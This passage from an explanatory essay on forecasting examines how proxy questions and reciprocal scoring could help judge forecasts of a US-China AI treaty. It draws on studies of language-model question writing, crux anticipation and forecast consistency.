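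How informative a question was also depended on who answered it. The 11 experts who rated questions put the chance of extinction at about 17% on average, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. The question of whether anyone would have built an AGI that passes tests of alignment (doing what its makers intend) by 2070 scored 14.7% of the maximum for informativeness among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which covers a related project, also found that sceptics and worried participants would mostly change their minds over different questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that people may not even divide the future into the same events. A question tree drawn up by arms control sceptics might therefore be of little use to optimists.

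### Later work with AI systems

Much of the work is writing the questions, and AI may remove most of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later, but writing informative questions is harder.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability with real prices instead of hypothetical updates. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, a language model read recent news and proposed one smaller question that should resolve within a 30-day window. Another model found when the smaller question resolved, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that with its average in the 24 hours after. Each smaller question resolves only one way, so they could not calculate the VOI of a single question. But if prices are right on average, the average D between the old and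 new prices equals the average VOI, so they could score each model over all its questions.

The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits (VOI with logarithms to base 2). A randomly chosen moment in the window averaged 0.007 bits, and the best moment in hindsight averaged 0.129. More capable models generally scored higher, so newer ones may do better. The invented treaty proxy would be worth 0.112 bits, seven times the best model's average. A two-year wait should reveal more than a month's news, but the assumed 17% of the variance is probably generous.

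Small differences in wording had large effects. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model proposed a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another about whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved on the arrests, which were worth 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and were worth 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues noticed that one model's questions often depended on announcements or statements of intent. Such questions moved prices but did less to improve other models' forecasts, which is a reason to avoid treaty proxies that a communiqué could satisfy.

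Asking forecasters what would change their minds may not reveal what their disagreements depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), Reber, Reber and colleagues had language models name in advance the points on which their forecasts of 15 Metaculus questions and 59 basketball games would differ. The points they named matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. Comparing many finished forecasts worked better. The forecasters were mostly small models, and people may be better at this. Still, a treaty project could make the same comparison with little effort by collecting written reasons from many forecasters before choosing its proxies.

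### Five proxies for an AI treaty

Each proxy in the table could resolve by the end of 2028.

| Proxy | Why it might matter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China publish a shared definition of the AI incidents they will report | Their new incident channel needs one | It is cheap and limits nothing |
| China puts one body in charge of evaluating dangerous models | A treaty needs someone to carry it out | Beijing could do it for domestic reasons |
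| The two governments hold a joint exercise in checking a training run | Rivals will want to verify any limits | They might keep it secret |
| They open formal negotiations on a binding agreement | A treaty nearly always needs this step | It is unlikely by 2028 |
| The winner of the 2028 US election has promised to seek binding limits on AI | New presidents often change policy on treaties | China would still have to agree |

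The joint exercise has a precedent in 1988, when US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, signed in 1974, entered into force in 1990. A single success is weak evidence, but a joint exercise requires a government to let in its rival's specialists. A government with no interest in limits would find it much easier to accept a shared definition of incidents.

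A calculation suggests that the opening of formal negotiations is a less informative proxy than it appears. The ten negotiations counted earlier, each with a formal mandate, succeeded at a rate of 7% a year, which gives about a 35% chance over the six years from 2029 to the end of 2034. If talks have a 10% chance of opening by the end of 2028, learning whether they open would remove only 1.6% of the variance in a 20% treaty forecast. With a 40% chance it would remove 9%. Proxy questions work best when their answers are uncertain. This one would also need careful rules for what counts as "formal", since forecasters seem to have doubted whether the New START talks of 2020 would qualify.

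On this evidence, the 45% in the worked example looks too high, since even formal negotiations would justify only about 35%. A forecaster who keeps the 45% has to believe that a joint exercise shows more commitment than opening formal negotiations does.

China's choice of an evaluator is the hardest proxy to interpret. It could prepare the country for an agreement or for regulating its own companies without one, so two reasonable forecasters might revise their treaty forecasts in opposite directions. Some proxies, such as a candidate's promise, will also need someone to judge the outcome. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" for questions that have no clear source for the answer.

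### What proxy scores leave untested

A conditional forecast does not estimate the effect of its condition. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more Covid deaths if the government imposes a mandate, because governments impose them when deaths are high, and still believe that the mandate would save lives. In the same way, a treaty is more likely after a joint exercise partly because the governments that would hold one already want a treaty. A foundation that persuaded two reluctant governments to hold an exercise should not expect to raise the chance from 20% to 45%. To estimate the effect of the exercise, forecasters would have to give the chance of a treaty if the exercise happened immediately and everything else stayed the same.

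The score on a proxy also tests only the forecast of the proxy. Suppose a second forecaster also gives the exercise a 30% chance but thinks it has no bearing on the treaty, and so leaves the chance of a treaty at 20% either way. Both forecasters get the same score in 2028, although they disagree about whether the exercise matters to the treaty. If there is no exercise, nobody can ever check the first forecaster's 45% chance of a treaty given an exercise. For a proxy with a 10% chance of happening, the forecast that depends on it would go untested nine times out of ten. If the exercise happens and a treaty follows, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.45/0.20, or 2.25 to 1.

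Forecasts conditional on election results have the same problem. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reviews forecasts of what would happen if each candidate won the 2020 US election. Forecasters expected three economic indicators to be about the same under either president, and nobody can check the half about a second consecutive Trump term. They also expected 100,000 to 300,000 Covid deaths, but the actual figure was about 750,000. The error came mostly from waves and variants that other forecasts missed too, which shows that a conditional forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to its condition.

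Researchers can at least test whether forecasters change their forecasts as they said they would, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong. *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) examined whether professional economic forecasters carried changes in their interest-rate projections through to their other forecasts, and found no strong evidence of systematic bias. Those forecasters had decades of data, which treaty forecasters lack. A treaty forecaster who said they would move to 45% after the exercise but stays at 22% either never believed the 45% or has seen other news, and should say which. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) ran consistency checks like those on the 25-year forecasts on AI forecasts of share returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found about the same amount of inconsistency at each horizon.

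Proxies rest on the hope that people who forecast the next two years well will also forecast the next ten better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports little support for this from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On the 38 questions that have resolved, accuracy did not correlate with people's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, so it could not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a forecast of no change.

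AI models that forecast better at short range may even do worse at long range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared 28 language models and found that the more capable ones forecast better at the shortest horizon (a correlation of +0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The more capable models extended trends further and scored worse when the trends broke. Accuracy on proxy questions close to the treaty's subject may carry over better than accuracy in a general tournament, though in the 25-year study experts beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

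Proxies can also be gamed. If journalists and investors treat a shared definition of incidents as a step towards a treaty, a government that wants good publicity has a reason to publish one, and the definition becomes weaker evidence. Using actions that require substantial resources as proxies, such as the joint exercise, reduces this problem. Forecasters can also inflate their own record by choosing proxies that almost certainly won't happen. Choosing proxies by their value of information (VOI) before anyone forecasts them prevents this.

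### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is another method, and it can score forecasts without a known outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If the members of one group expect the other to work hard and forecast honestly, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

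The weakness of rewarding forecasters for agreement is that any shared answer earns the reward. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they agree on the number of pandemic deaths over the next century. If all three say zero without doing any work, none of them gains by changing their answer. They will settle on a well-researched answer only if they know that at least one of them will always do the research.

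Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to Brier scoring, reciprocal scoring (which compared their forecasts with those of a panel of superforecasters) or no scoring. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, covering each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (p = .03). In a separate study, they asked two teams of a dozen top forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US Covid deaths. Nobody could have scored these forecasts without reciprocal scoring.

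The test covered less than a month and subjects with plenty of public data. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that the method would be worth using even if its gains reached only one to five years ahead. Using it for an AI treaty raises two further problems. First, forecasters have a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know, such as a conversation with a Chinese official. Karger and colleagues answer that if each person in a group of 50 has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That reasoning works for an obscure article but not for a diplomatic secret. Second, the two groups could agree only because both had looked up the Metaculus forecast and converged on it.

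Organisers could use both methods. They could score the 30% forecast of the joint exercise in 2028 against what happens, and use reciprocal scoring to give forecasters a reason to think hard about the 45% and the 9.3%, only one of which can ever be checked against a real outcome.
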